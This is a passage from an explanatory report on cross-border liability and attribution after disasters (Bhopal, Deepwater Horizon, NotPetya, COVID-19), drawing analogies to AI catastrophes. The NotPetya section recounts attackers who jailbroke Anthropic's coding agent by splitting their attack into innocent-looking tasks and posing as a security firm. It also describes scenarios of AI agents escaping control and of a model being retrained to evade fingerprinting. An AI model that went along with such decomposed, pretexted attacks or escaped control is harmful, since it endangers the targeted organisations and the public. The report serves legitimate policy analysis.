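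BP was ultimately responsible for interpreting a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed. To save money, it had used leftover material in the test, which distorted the reading, and it then accepted the wrong result. Barbier called its conduct reckless. Transocean's crew reacted too slowly as the pressure rose, though they had only minutes to respond to a situation BP had created over a much longer time. Transocean had also poorly maintained the device that should have shut the well.

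Barbier assigned Halliburton 3% of the fault, for monitoring the well badly. Its cement was also unstable, and he called its conduct over the cement, which included destroying computer simulations afterward, "egregious". He assigned no fault for any of this because he found that the unstable cement had not caused the blowout. An AI developer with a very poor safety record might likewise owe little for a catastrophe if its worst failures did not contribute to it.

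These percentages did not determine who paid. BP's contracts obliged it to cover certain claims against its contractors, and Barbier enforced them, so BP had to pay claims for pollution that Transocean's negligence had helped cause. Transocean still paid $1 billion to settle its own civil penalties for the spill. Fortune (2015) reported that BP paid $125 million towards Transocean's legal fees when the companies settled their remaining disputes.

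Barbier also ruled that BP p.l.c., the parent company in London, was not liable under maritime law, and that the liable companies were American subsidiaries. This made little practical difference, because BP's American business was very valuable and the group wanted to keep it.

### What Mexico received

Three Mexican states sued in September 2010, and a fourth, Yucatán, sued in 2013. They lost for two reasons unrelated to how careful BP had been.

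The Oil Pollution Act lets a foreigner claim only if a treaty or similar agreement allows it, or if the US Secretary of State has certified that the foreigner's country offers Americans a comparable remedy. Mexico had neither. Yucatán argued that Mexican law offered such a remedy, but in 2018 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana held in its *Order & Reasons* that only the Secretary of State could decide that.

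The Mexican states also claimed under general maritime law, which does not compensate for economic loss caused by damage to someone else's property. Their claims failed because the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit found in *In re: Deepwater Horizon* (2015) that the waters and shores belonged to Mexico's federal government. American businesses could claim lost profits under the Oil Pollution Act even if they did not own what the oil damaged.

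Mexico's federal government sued BP in 2013. In 2018 it settled for $25.5 million, none of which was to go to Mexican citizens, according to Axios' *BP paid off Mexican government with $25 million after major oil spill*. By then, BP had paid American fishermen and businesses more than $10 billion. Campaigners alleged that Mexico settled cheaply while it was seeking BP's investment in its newly opened oil industry. Hart Energy reported that a civic group filed a class action against BP in Mexico City in 2015, but the suit does not appear to have led to a payment.

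### Why the sums were so different

| | Bhopal | Deepwater Horizon, American claims | Deepwater Horizon, Mexican claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' home | India | United States | Mexico |
| Court | Indian, after an American court declined | American | American, which dismissed the four states' claims |
| Assets within reach of that court | About $63 million | BP's American business | BP's American business |
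| Government pressure | India sued, then settled for 14% of its claim | The White House secured $20 billion in eight weeks | Mexico sued after three years and settled after eight |
| Paid | $470 million | Most of the $61.6 billion | $25.5 million |

Prices roughly doubled between 1989 and 2016, so BP's bill was about 65 times Union Carbide's in real terms. The comparison is rough because BP was a far larger company and American law lets the government charge heavily for pollution itself, apart from anyone's losses. The Mexican claims were also weaker on the facts, since the parties never agreed on whether oil had reached Mexican waters.

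No plausible adjustment for these factors makes up for the difference between thousands of deaths and eleven. The best explanation is that in 2010 one government had the motive and the power to make BP pay. The United States represented the victims and controlled the drilling licences, the courts and much of BP's property. After Bhopal, India represented the victims, but very little of Union Carbide's property was in India, and the American government appears to have put no comparable pressure on the company.

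The Mexican claims suggest that being able to reach a company's assets is not enough to get compensation. Mexican states sued the same companies in the same court over the spill, but got nothing because American law gave them no right to claim.

The Indian government, which had taken over its citizens' claims, also contributed to the result. It opposed a $350 million settlement that American lawyers were negotiating in the 1980s, eventually obtained only $120 million more, and waited until 2010 to argue that the sum was inadequate.

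### Suing the developer at home

People harmed by a model built in another country would usually be in a position more like that of the Bhopal victims than that of fishermen in Louisiana. Suppose an AI agent wipes the records of a hospital chain in country P, costing the chain $100 million. An American developer built the model, and a small software company in P sold the agent to the hospitals.

The chain could sue in the United States. The developer would ask the court to dismiss the case because the hospitals, the damaged computers and the software company are all in P. The chain would have a better answer than the Bhopal victims had, because the developer trained and tested the model in America. If the agent ran on the developer's own servers, the harmful actions also took place in America. The people who best understood the model would be in California, whereas Union Carbide could point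 to 193 witnesses in India.

Some courts have become more willing to keep such cases. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the mining company Vedanta in England over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The court accepted that Vedanta might have its own duty of care if it had taken over or supervised the subsidiary's operations, and that the villagers might not get justice in Zambia because they could not fund the case there. Under that approach, the evidence of American audits and designs at Bhopal could have carried much more weight.

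Keeping the case in America would not guarantee that American law applied. Keenan thought he would probably have had to apply Indian law if the Bhopal case had stayed in New York. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which stops a defendant from blaming the AI's autonomy, might therefore not apply. A future American statute on AI disasters could also exclude foreign claimants, as the Oil Pollution Act did.

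Holding the parent company liable should be easier for an AI catastrophe than it was for Bhopal. Shareholders are not normally liable for their company's debts, so the Indian government had to argue that Union Carbide, a shareholder in the company that ran the plant, had controlled the plant or designed it negligently. An AI developer usually builds the model itself, so a claimant can accuse it directly of negligence. Developers often serve customers abroad through a local subsidiary, commonly an Irish one for Europe, but a contract with the subsidiary does not excuse the company that trained the model. A claim against the parent becomes harder if the group puts the model and its risks into a subsidiary with little money.

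### When contracts shift the loss to the deployer

The Deepwater Horizon contracts moved liability towards BP, the party best able to pay. Contracts for AI models tend to move it away from the party best able to pay. Developers' standard business terms commonly limit what they owe a customer to about a year's fees and require the customer to cover many claims arising from the customer's own product.

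These terms bind the software company, but not the hospital chain if it never agreed to them. It matters a great deal whom the chain sues. Say the software company has $5 million and paid the developer $200,000 in fees. If the chain sues only the software company, the software company can turn to the developer for $200,000 at most, so the chain will recover no more than

$5 million + $0.2 million = $5.2 million,

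about 5% of its loss.

If the chain sues both the developer and the software company, and the court assigns the developer 70% of the fault, the amount recovered depends on how the law divides liability. If each defendant owes only its own share, the chain gets $70 million from the developer and $5 million from the software company. If each is liable for the whole, the developer must pay whatever the software company cannot, and the chain recovers all $100 million. After paying the chain, the developer might use the contract to claim reimbursement and bankrupt the software company.

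### Enforcing a judgment abroad

The chain might prefer to sue at home, where it knows the law and has its witnesses. If it wins, it will still have to collect from a developer that owns nothing in P.

Most American states have laws like New York's, under which courts generally recognise foreign money judgments. They make exceptions, notably where the foreign procedure was unfair or the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant. Jurisdiction was not in dispute after Bhopal, because Union Carbide had consented to it. A developer with no presence in P could argue that selling a software company there access to its model did not subject it to P's courts.

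A court judgment against a company does not guarantee that claimants will be paid. In 2011 an Ecuadorian court ordered the oil company Chevron to pay for pollution in the Amazon, a sum later set at about $9.5 billion. Chevron had no assets in Ecuador, so the claimants had to seek payment abroad. In 2014 an American judge found that their lawyer had obtained the judgment by fraud, and barred its enforcement in the United States. The fraud makes the case unusual, but the claimants also failed in Canada, where the courts would not let them collect the parent company's debt from its Canadian subsidiary. That obstacle could arise in cases without fraud.

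A treaty adopted at The Hague in 2019 requires its members to enforce one another's civil judgments, but it would be of limited help to the hospital chain. Its rule for accidents covers death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and applies only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. Wiped records may not count as tangible property, and the developer did its work in America. The United States signed the treaty in 2022, but signing alone does not bind it.

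Doubts like these reduce what a claimant will accept. If the chain has a 40% chance of enforcing its $100 million judgment and must spend $10 million trying, the judgment is worth

(0.4 × $100 million) − $10 million = $30 million,

and the developer can settle for little more than that. India's judges were making a similar calculation in 1989.

Before a catastrophe, a government can improve its chances of collecting compensation. Country P could refuse to let developers sell access to their models there unless they accept its courts' jurisdiction and keep insurance or other assets within its reach. The White House obtained similar security from BP after the spill by having it set aside American assets. A country with a large market could probably impose these conditions on AI developers, but they might withdraw from a small one.

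## The NotPetya cyberattack and the naming of a state that denies it

Everyone knew whose factory had failed at Bhopal and whose well had caused the Deepwater Horizon spill, but nobody has admitted to releasing NotPetya, malicious software that disabled computers around the world in June 2017. Western governments blamed the Russian military almost eight months later. Russia denied it and has paid the victims nothing. An AI catastrophe with a state behind it could easily take the same course.

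### The attack and its cost

Many companies in Ukraine use an accounting program called M.E.Doc to send tax data to the government. By April 2017, hackers had broken into its maker's systems, and they used the program's updates to open a way into its customers' networks. On 27 June they released NotPetya, which scrambled the files on each computer it reached and displayed a ransom demand. Some victims paid, but the software had no way to recover the files. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore called the attack destructive rather than criminal extortion, according to Help Net Security's *UK government officially blames Russia for NotPetya attack*.

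NotPetya spread by itself, partly through a flaw in Microsoft software that became public when hacking tools leaked from the US National Security Agency (Council on Foreign Relations, *Cyber Week Review*, 2018). Merck, an American drug company, had a server in Ukraine that fetched M.E.Doc updates automatically. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds and eventually more than 40,000 (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company*, 2023). NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the largest oil producer, Rosneft.

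The usual estimate of the worldwide loss is $10 billion, which The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit* gives as a minimum and CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* as a maximum. The security firm ESET put 80% of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). That share probably refers to infected computers, not money. Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion from its insurers, the Danish shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million, and the American food company Mondelez claimed $100 million. Together they account for

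$1.4 billion + $0.3 billion + $0.1 billion = $1.8 billion,

or 18% of $10 billion, and other multinationals such as FedEx lost hundreds of millions more.

The New Jersey court found no evidence that NotPetya had injured or killed anyone. But Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, went about a week without the computer systems it used for surgery and cardiology.

### From accusation to indictment

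| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine |
| 1 July 2017 | Ukraine's security service blames Russia |
| 15 February 2018 | Britain, the United States and several allies name the Russian military, and Moscow denies it |
| 15 March 2018 | The United States announces sanctions that cite NotPetya |
| 30 July 2020 | The European Union imposes its first sanctions over cyberattacks |
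| October 2020 | A US grand jury charges six Russian officers |

Britain attributed the NotPetya attack in two steps, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. The National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible". Ministers then considered that assessment together with "the broader context" and judged that the Kremlin was responsible, so the step from the military to the Kremlin was a political judgment. President Putin's office replied that it "categorically denies the allegations", The Washington Times (2018) reported.

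The White House promised "international consequences", but its sanctions a month later changed little for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections*, the United States had already sanctioned the GRU and four of the six listed officials in December 2016. The European sanctions of 2020 froze the assets of six people and three organisations over four cyber operations, including NotPetya, and barred those people from travelling to the EU.

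The indictment went furthest, accusing six officers of GRU Unit 74455, four of whom had allegedly written parts of NotPetya. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, so the prosecutors will probably never have to prove their case.

None of these measures gave the victims any money. Freezing an official's assets does not transfer them to anyone else, and sovereign immunity generally kept companies from suing Russia in their own countries' courts. In 2019 a federal judge in New York cited that immunity in dismissing the Democratic Party's lawsuit against Russia over the hacking of its emails.

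### How analysts identify an attacker

Analysts start with technical traces, such as the servers an attacker used and how the code is written. Within days, ESET linked NotPetya to a group that had been attacking Ukrainian companies, because the malware's code resembled the group's earlier tools.

Such a match is strong evidence only if other people would be unlikely to produce it. Suppose that before examining some malicious software, analysts think it equally likely that a certain military unit or somebody else wrote it. They then find a routine the unit has used before. If they would expect to find the routine in 90% of the unit's programs and 10% of other people's, the chance that the unit wrote this one is

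0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

If imitators copy the routine so often that it appears in 45% of other people's programs, the chance falls to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.45) ≈ 67%.

Attackers sometimes imitate one another. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of it resembled the work of North Korean hackers. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, showed that someone had forged one of the resemblances. The American indictment attributed the software to the same GRU unit as NotPetya.

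Governments can add evidence that private analysts lack, including intercepted messages and reports from informants. In rare cases they catch the hackers in person. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence disrupted an attempt by four GRU officers to break into the Wi-Fi network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The Council of the European Union later published the passport numbers of some of them.

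Motive is also evidence of responsibility, but it can mislead. Russia was already fighting Ukraine, and NotPetya struck on the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, but anyone who wanted to frame Russia would have picked a similar target and date. The damage to Russian companies does not rule out Russia, because Britain's explanation that the software spread indiscriminately fits the evidence.

Governments publish little of this evidence, because revealing an intercept shows the other side which of its communications are insecure. In February 2018 the White House offered no evidence. According to Wired-Gov's *Russian military 'almost certainly' responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018), the British agency mentioned "a high level of planning, research and technical capability", which would describe several countries' hackers. The 2020 indictment gave far more detail, after more than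 two years of work by the FBI with help from five foreign governments and from Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter.

The evidence against Russia is strong. Several governments and private analysts reached the same conclusion, and prosecutors charged named individuals. But in February 2018, a neutral country had little basis for judging the accusation except its trust in the British and American governments.

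### Why governments avoided a legal claim

The British and American statements condemned Russia without invoking state responsibility or asking for compensation. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (2019) was more explicit, stating in its preamble that sanctions do not amount to attributing an attack to a state and that attribution is "a sovereign political decision". EU governments nevertheless sanctioned the GRU unit itself, and under Article 4 of the 2001 Articles on state responsibility a military unit's official acts are the state's acts. Russia's legal responsibility followed almost automatically from the governments' own finding, but they chose not to assert it.

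Travel bans and asset freezes can count as retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act that a state may take without showing that anyone broke international law. According to CCDCOE's *Si vis cyber pacem, para sanctiones*, targeting people and organisations also let the EU keep talking to the governments behind them.

A legal claim would have been much harder. Russia had not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a claimant would have had to find a treaty that covered the attack. It would also have had to disclose intelligence and say which rule Russia had broken. The British statement accused Russia of disregarding Ukraine's sovereignty, but three months later Britain's attorney general argued that international law contains no specific rule against violating sovereignty by cyber means. Governments that run their own cyber operations have reason to leave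 such rules vague.

Damages would have been less of an obstacle. Marques counts unintended spread among the foreseeable results a state should answer for, and gives the example of Stuxnet, software that attacked Iranian industrial equipment and then spread elsewhere. On that reasoning, Russia would owe compensation for Merck's losses as well as Ukraine's, because NotPetya spread automatically and its makers had put it into software that multinational companies used.

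### Effective control and overall control

If the GRU had paid a criminal gang to release NotPetya, the gang's conduct would have been attributable to Russia only if Russia had instructed, directed or controlled it. International courts have disagreed about how much control is enough.

The International Court of Justice set out the effective control test in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras and helped select their targets. It still declined to treat the rebels' crimes as American acts, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States controlled the operations in which the crimes occurred.

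In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser standard, overall control, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Under this test, an organised armed group's acts count as a state's if the state equips or finances the group and helps plan its military activity in general. The tribunal kept a stricter rule for individuals and unorganised groups, whose acts become the state's only if the state gave specific instructions or publicly endorsed the acts afterwards. In 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility and kept its own stricter test.

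The table applies both tests to some ways in which a state might use hackers.

| Arrangement | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| Officers tell a gang which company to attack and when | Met | Met |
| The state funds a disciplined armed group and helps plan its campaign, but the group chooses each target | Not met | Met |
| The state gives tools and money to a loose online network | Not met | Not met |
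| Police know about a gang and leave it alone | Not met | Not met |

Private hackers often fall into the last two rows. A state can benefit from their attacks without giving them orders, and the hackers rarely resemble an army. The injured state could still allege a failure of due diligence, but it would have to show what the other government knew.

The policy argument for the looser test is stronger, because the strict test rewards a state for keeping its instructions vague. But the looser test would also make states answer for crimes they had not chosen, and a government that had armed a group for one purpose might face retaliation over something different.

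AI would make both tests harder to meet. One hacker with many AI agents may be able to do work that once took an organised team, and would need less money or training from a state. The hacker would also exchange fewer messages with other people, leaving less of the evidence that proves control. A person with a thousand agents is still an individual, so even the tribunal's looser approach would require specific instructions.

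### What the insurance cases decided

With no prospect of payment from Russia, Merck turned to its insurers. It had $1.75 billion of property cover above a $150 million deductible. Many insurers settled, but eight, with $699 million at stake, refused to pay. Their policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, and their consultant had concluded that people acting for Russia were very likely behind NotPetya. Merck contested that conclusion, although the White House had publicly blamed Russia in 2018.

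The courts never decided who launched NotPetya. In May 2023 the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division held that the exclusion requires military action. An attack on a civilian company that supplied accounting software to civilian customers did not qualify, whoever was behind it. The judges rejected the insurers' argument that "hostile" covers any government act done out of ill will, noting that courts must read exclusions narrowly and that the insurer has to prove that one applies.

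The judges compared earlier cases. One court had applied a war exclusion when a military flare burned down a milk plant near Saigon, but another had refused to apply one when hijackers destroyed a Pan American airliner. They declined to say which cyberattacks such an exclusion might cover.

New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling, but the remaining insurers settled on the eve of the hearing in January 2024, on confidential terms (Bloomberg Law, *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim*, 2024). Mondelez and its insurer, Zurich, settled on the day their trial was due to end, so the court never ruled on the exclusion (Wood, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*, 2022). The only appellate decision therefore comes from one American state and interprets an old clause.

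In August 2022 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its members to exclude state-backed attacks from specialised cyber policies that began on or after 31 March 2023. According to Browne Jacobson's *State backed cyber attacks*, the exclusion had to cover war and any state-backed attack that significantly impairs a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Some Lloyd's insurers complained that competitors elsewhere did not face the same restrictions, and Lloyd's updated its requirements in May 2024, as DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024) explains.

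The new wording makes coverage depend partly on attribution, a question the New Jersey court had avoided. Under model clauses that London insurers published in 2021, attribution depends mainly on whether the government of the country where the damaged computers are located has blamed another state for the attack. If no government has done so, the insurer must prove that a state was responsible, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions*. A government that names a culprit might therefore cause its own companies to lose their cover. Those companies could press it to stay silent, while insurers would want it to name the state responsible.

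In the hypothetical catastrophe, the attack on hospitals and payment systems would probably be severe enough to trigger such an exclusion. Insurers would have to pay if the agent had malfunctioned while a private party was using it, but could refuse if State Y had directed Firm B to use it. They might withhold payment during the ten days when nobody knew which had happened, and an early accusation against State Y would strengthen their position even if it proved wrong.

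### What a model provider can see

Investigators of NotPetya had to work backwards from damaged computers, but a company that runs an AI model for its customers may be able to see an attacker's instructions, because they pass through its servers.

In November 2025, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed such a case. In mid-September it had detected people using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations around the world, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The attackers had split the operation into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, closed the accounts and notified victims. It judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

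In that case, the public accusation came about two months after detection, compared with almost eight months for NotPetya. The records could show what the users asked for, which agents carried it out and how much a human supervised them.

Such records are weaker evidence of a state's involvement. Users can open accounts with a false name or a stolen payment card, and their instructions to an AI model do not show who gave them orders. Anthropic published its conclusion about state sponsorship but not its evidence, much as Britain and the United States had done over NotPetya. A developer also has an interest in who is blamed, because a failure of its safeguards looks more excusable if the attacker was foreign and sophisticated. That interest is even stronger when the developer's own agents are the attackers, as at Hugging Face.

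### Models that leave no records

The advantage disappears if attackers run the model on their own computers. They can do this if the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or if they have stolen the weights.

Researchers can sometimes identify which model an AI system uses. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese sent prepared questions to AI systems and compared the answers with those of known models in *LLMmap*, a paper presented at a security conference in 2025. Their method distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy, using as few as eight exchanges. But investigators can use it only while the attacker's system is still answering questions, and attackers could retrain a model to change its answers.

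Knowing which model was used also doesn't reveal who used it. Analysts knew that one of NotPetya's components had come from the National Security Agency, but they didn't take that as proof that the United States had launched the attack. A copied AI model could cause more confusion. If a gang trained its own model on a Chinese model's answers, the copy might behave enough like the original to cast suspicion on the Chinese developer or its government.

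Another approach is to label agents in advance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared technical systems that would tie an agent's actions to its user or another responsible party. A bank or hospital could then refuse to deal with agents that lacked an identifier. This would help most with accidents involving agents that use services normally. An agent that breaks in through a security flaw never has to present an identifier, and a hostile state would not issue honest ones.

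Investigators would probably find it easiest to identify careless companies that keep records and cooperate, and hardest to identify states and criminals who plan ahead. A catastrophe caused by a state or criminals might at first look like a company's carelessness, since a state could steal the company's model and leave traces that pointed to the company.

### Officials facing an attack of unknown origin

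The American research organisation RAND has tested how officials might react in the meantime. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, the first held in spring 2025. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on how to respond.

In the first round, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set one week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

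In every run, the players' advice in the first round depended on whom they suspected:

- **China.** Players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** They wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- **An AI agent outside human control.** They wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

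The players saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Fear of further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive action. They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

Many players also thought the government lacked the means to analyse an AI attack quickly. Much of the expertise is in private companies, and officials would need information from whoever owned the affected networks. That is a serious weakness if one of those companies might be to blame.

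Of the 50 players in the exercises, 17 were current or former officials. The fourth group was all officials, but the third had only one among its twelve players. The organisers also adjusted the scenario between runs, and Smith and colleagues describe the discussions but do not count how many players favoured each response. The findings are therefore better evidence of the dilemma than of what a real government would do.

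The story also gave the players the correct answer after a week. Western governments took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, though their intelligence agencies may have known much sooner, and Moscow has never accepted the attribution. In a real crisis, China might truthfully deny involvement and Washington might not believe it. The exercises did not test what players would do after acting against the wrong state.

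RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila have since used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals use a government-backed AI model to launch large-scale cyberattacks. Under either control test, the government's support for the model would not make the attacks its own. A foreign victim could still ask whether the government had taken reasonable care over a system it helped fund, and would find it harder to believe that officials had known nothing about it.

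## The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

Investigators knew that somebody had built and released NotPetya, but scientists still do not know whether anyone was at fault for COVID-19. The disease appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. American and Chinese officials have blamed each other's countries for the pandemic since March 2020. The leading AI developers are in the same two countries, so the dispute gives some indication of how their governments would behave after an AI catastrophe of uncertain origin.

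### Spillover or laboratory accident

The two main hypotheses are natural spillover, in which an infected animal passed the virus to people, and a research-related accident. An accident need not involve an engineered virus, since a researcher could have caught a natural one from a sample or a bat.

The case for spillover centres on Wuhan's Huanan market. Many of the earliest known patients had worked or shopped there or lived nearby, and traders sold live wild mammals of species that can catch the virus. Swabs from some stalls contained both the virus and genetic material from raccoon dogs. But nobody has found an infected animal. The authorities closed the market on 1 January 2020, and the wild mammals were gone before investigators could test them. Doctors may also have made the cluster look larger than it was by looking for patients with a link to the market.

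Suspicion of an accident centres on the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a state laboratory with a large collection of bat coronaviruses. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents an accident as the true origin. It argues that the institute worked at inadequate safety levels, that some of its researchers fell ill in autumn 2019 and that evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now. The illnesses would be important evidence if they were COVID-19, but American intelligence agencies reported in 2023 that the symptoms could equally have come from other diseases. Missing evidence also counts against an accident, since nobody has shown that the institute held this virus or a close enough ancestor.

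### What WHO's experts concluded

In 2021 WHO appointed an international panel of 27 experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), which published its assessment on 27 June 2025. The panel concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggests spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal (WHO, 2025). It could not rule out a laboratory accident, and WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses must remain on the table. In *COVID's origins*, an article in *Nature*, 23 of the 27 original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

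China had not given the panel or WHO the following information:

- hundreds of genetic sequences from people infected early in the pandemic
- more detail about the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets
- information about the work and safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories

The sequences could help show whether the virus entered the human population once or several times. Market records could lead to the farms that supplied the animals, and laboratory records could show whether anyone had handled a related virus. Gaps in these data therefore affect both hypotheses. China could have reasons to hide either answer, including a market origin, because it had known since the SARS outbreak of 2002–04 that the wildlife trade could spread coronaviruses. China says it has shared more data on the question than any other country.

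### How the intelligence agencies differ

American intelligence agencies have never agreed on the origin of COVID-19. The table lists the positions that they or officials have made public, along with one German assessment that the press uncovered in 2025.

| Body | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four US agencies (2023) | Natural | Low |
| FBI (2023) | Laboratory accident | Moderate |
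| US Department of Energy (2023) | Laboratory accident | Low |
| CIA (2025) | Laboratory accident | Low |
| Germany's foreign intelligence service (2020) | Laboratory accident | 80–95% probability |

Intelligence analysts say they have "low confidence" in a judgement when the information behind it is scarce, fragmentary or hard to check. The term describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that the judgement is true. In January 2025 the CIA moved from undecided to favouring an accident, still with low confidence, so by its own account the change is only weak evidence for an accident. All the American intelligence agencies agreed in 2023 that the virus was not a biological weapon.

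The dispute has since become part of domestic American politics. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, released hundreds of pages of documents and accused Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious disease expert, of steering intelligence agencies away from the laboratory theory, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory*. China's government suggested in an official paper of April 2025 that the virus might have emerged earlier in the United States, a theory that SAGO did not adopt.

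### Why no government has brought an international claim

No state has taken China to an international court over the pandemic. A claimant would first have to choose which cause to allege, because the legal argument depends on it. The Wuhan Institute of Virology belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, so a claimant could try to attribute a laboratory accident to China. If a trader's animal started the outbreak, the claimant would have to show that China failed to exercise due diligence over the wildlife trade.

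A complaint about late warning would not require that choice. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among WHO's members, a country must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website, and Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January. China may well have broken the rule. But the regulations do not provide for compensation, and disputes go to arbitration only if both states agree.

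Some lawyers have suggested another way to bring a case before the International Court of Justice, through a clause in WHO's constitution that covers disputes about the constitution. The clause would probably not cover the causes of an outbreak. As with Moscow's late disclosure after Chernobyl, a claimant would also have to prove what an earlier warning would have prevented. Many governments did little in February 2020, after WHO had declared an emergency, so an earlier warning might not have changed their response.

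### Missouri's suit against China

In April 2020 the state of Missouri instead sued in US courts, bringing four claims against nine Chinese defendants, including the national government, the Communist Party, the city of Wuhan and the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

Both countries now follow the restrictive theory of immunity, under which a foreign government can be sued over non-governmental acts, such as trading, but not over acts of government. A federal appeal court held that all nine defendants were immune from Missouri's claims about causing and spreading the disease, and that only one claim fell within an exception. That claim alleged that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, which a private company could also do, and that this had directly affected the United States.

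China did not appear in court. On 7 March 2025 Judge Stephen Limbaugh entered a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not respond. American law still required Missouri to prove its case with satisfactory evidence, but the judge accepted evidence that nobody had contradicted. Missouri had by then recast its claim under antitrust law, which allows triple damages. He found that hoarding had cost or would cost the state $8.04 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051, and about $0.12 billion in dearer equipment:

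3 × ($8.04 billion + $0.12 billion) ≈ $24.5 billion.

The Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit* calls the damages "fanciful". The judge did not discuss how to separate the effect of the mask shortage from everything else that hurt Missouri's economy, such as the state's own late stay-at-home order. Almost 99% of the loss before tripling depends on how those effects are separated. He also treated the nine defendants as one, although they included a research institute, which does not control exports.

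The Missouri Attorney General's Office has presented the ruling as proof that China "caused and exacerbated" the pandemic. But the appeal court had already barred the claims that China caused it, so the award compensates Missouri only for hoarding. Immunity might similarly limit claims over a state-run AI system. If a ministry's AI agent disabled foreign hospitals, immunity would probably block a claim for the attack, but a hospital that had bought a faulty AI service from the same ministry might be able to sue over the sale.

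### Why Missouri has not collected

A foreign state's property has its own immunity, which is broader than the state's immunity from suit. Missouri can seize the Chinese government's American property only if China used it for the commercial activity behind the claim, in this case hoarding. Treasury bonds would hardly qualify. Missouri also cannot take property merely because its owner is Chinese. The blog gives the example of Smithfield Foods, a pork producer in Missouri whose owner, a private Chinese group, was not a defendant.

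Missouri could more easily seize property belonging to the Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, because the law gives less protection to the property of separate state bodies. It is unclear whether either owns anything in the United States. Missouri also notified them of the suit by email, which may have been invalid. In November 2025 Missouri asked the US State Department to deliver the judgment to six of the defendants, but not to these two.

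Mississippi won a similar default judgment for more than $25 billion that month, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025). Hubei province, which contains Wuhan, and the Academy of Sciences ignored Missouri's case for six years, then asked the federal court on 31 August 2026 to set aside Missouri's judgment. They argued that the court had no power to hear the case and that the judgment interfered with foreign affairs, according to The Epoch Times (2026), a newspaper hostile to Beijing. Missouri replied that the challenge came too late. The court does not appear to have ruled.

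### The countersuit in Wuhan

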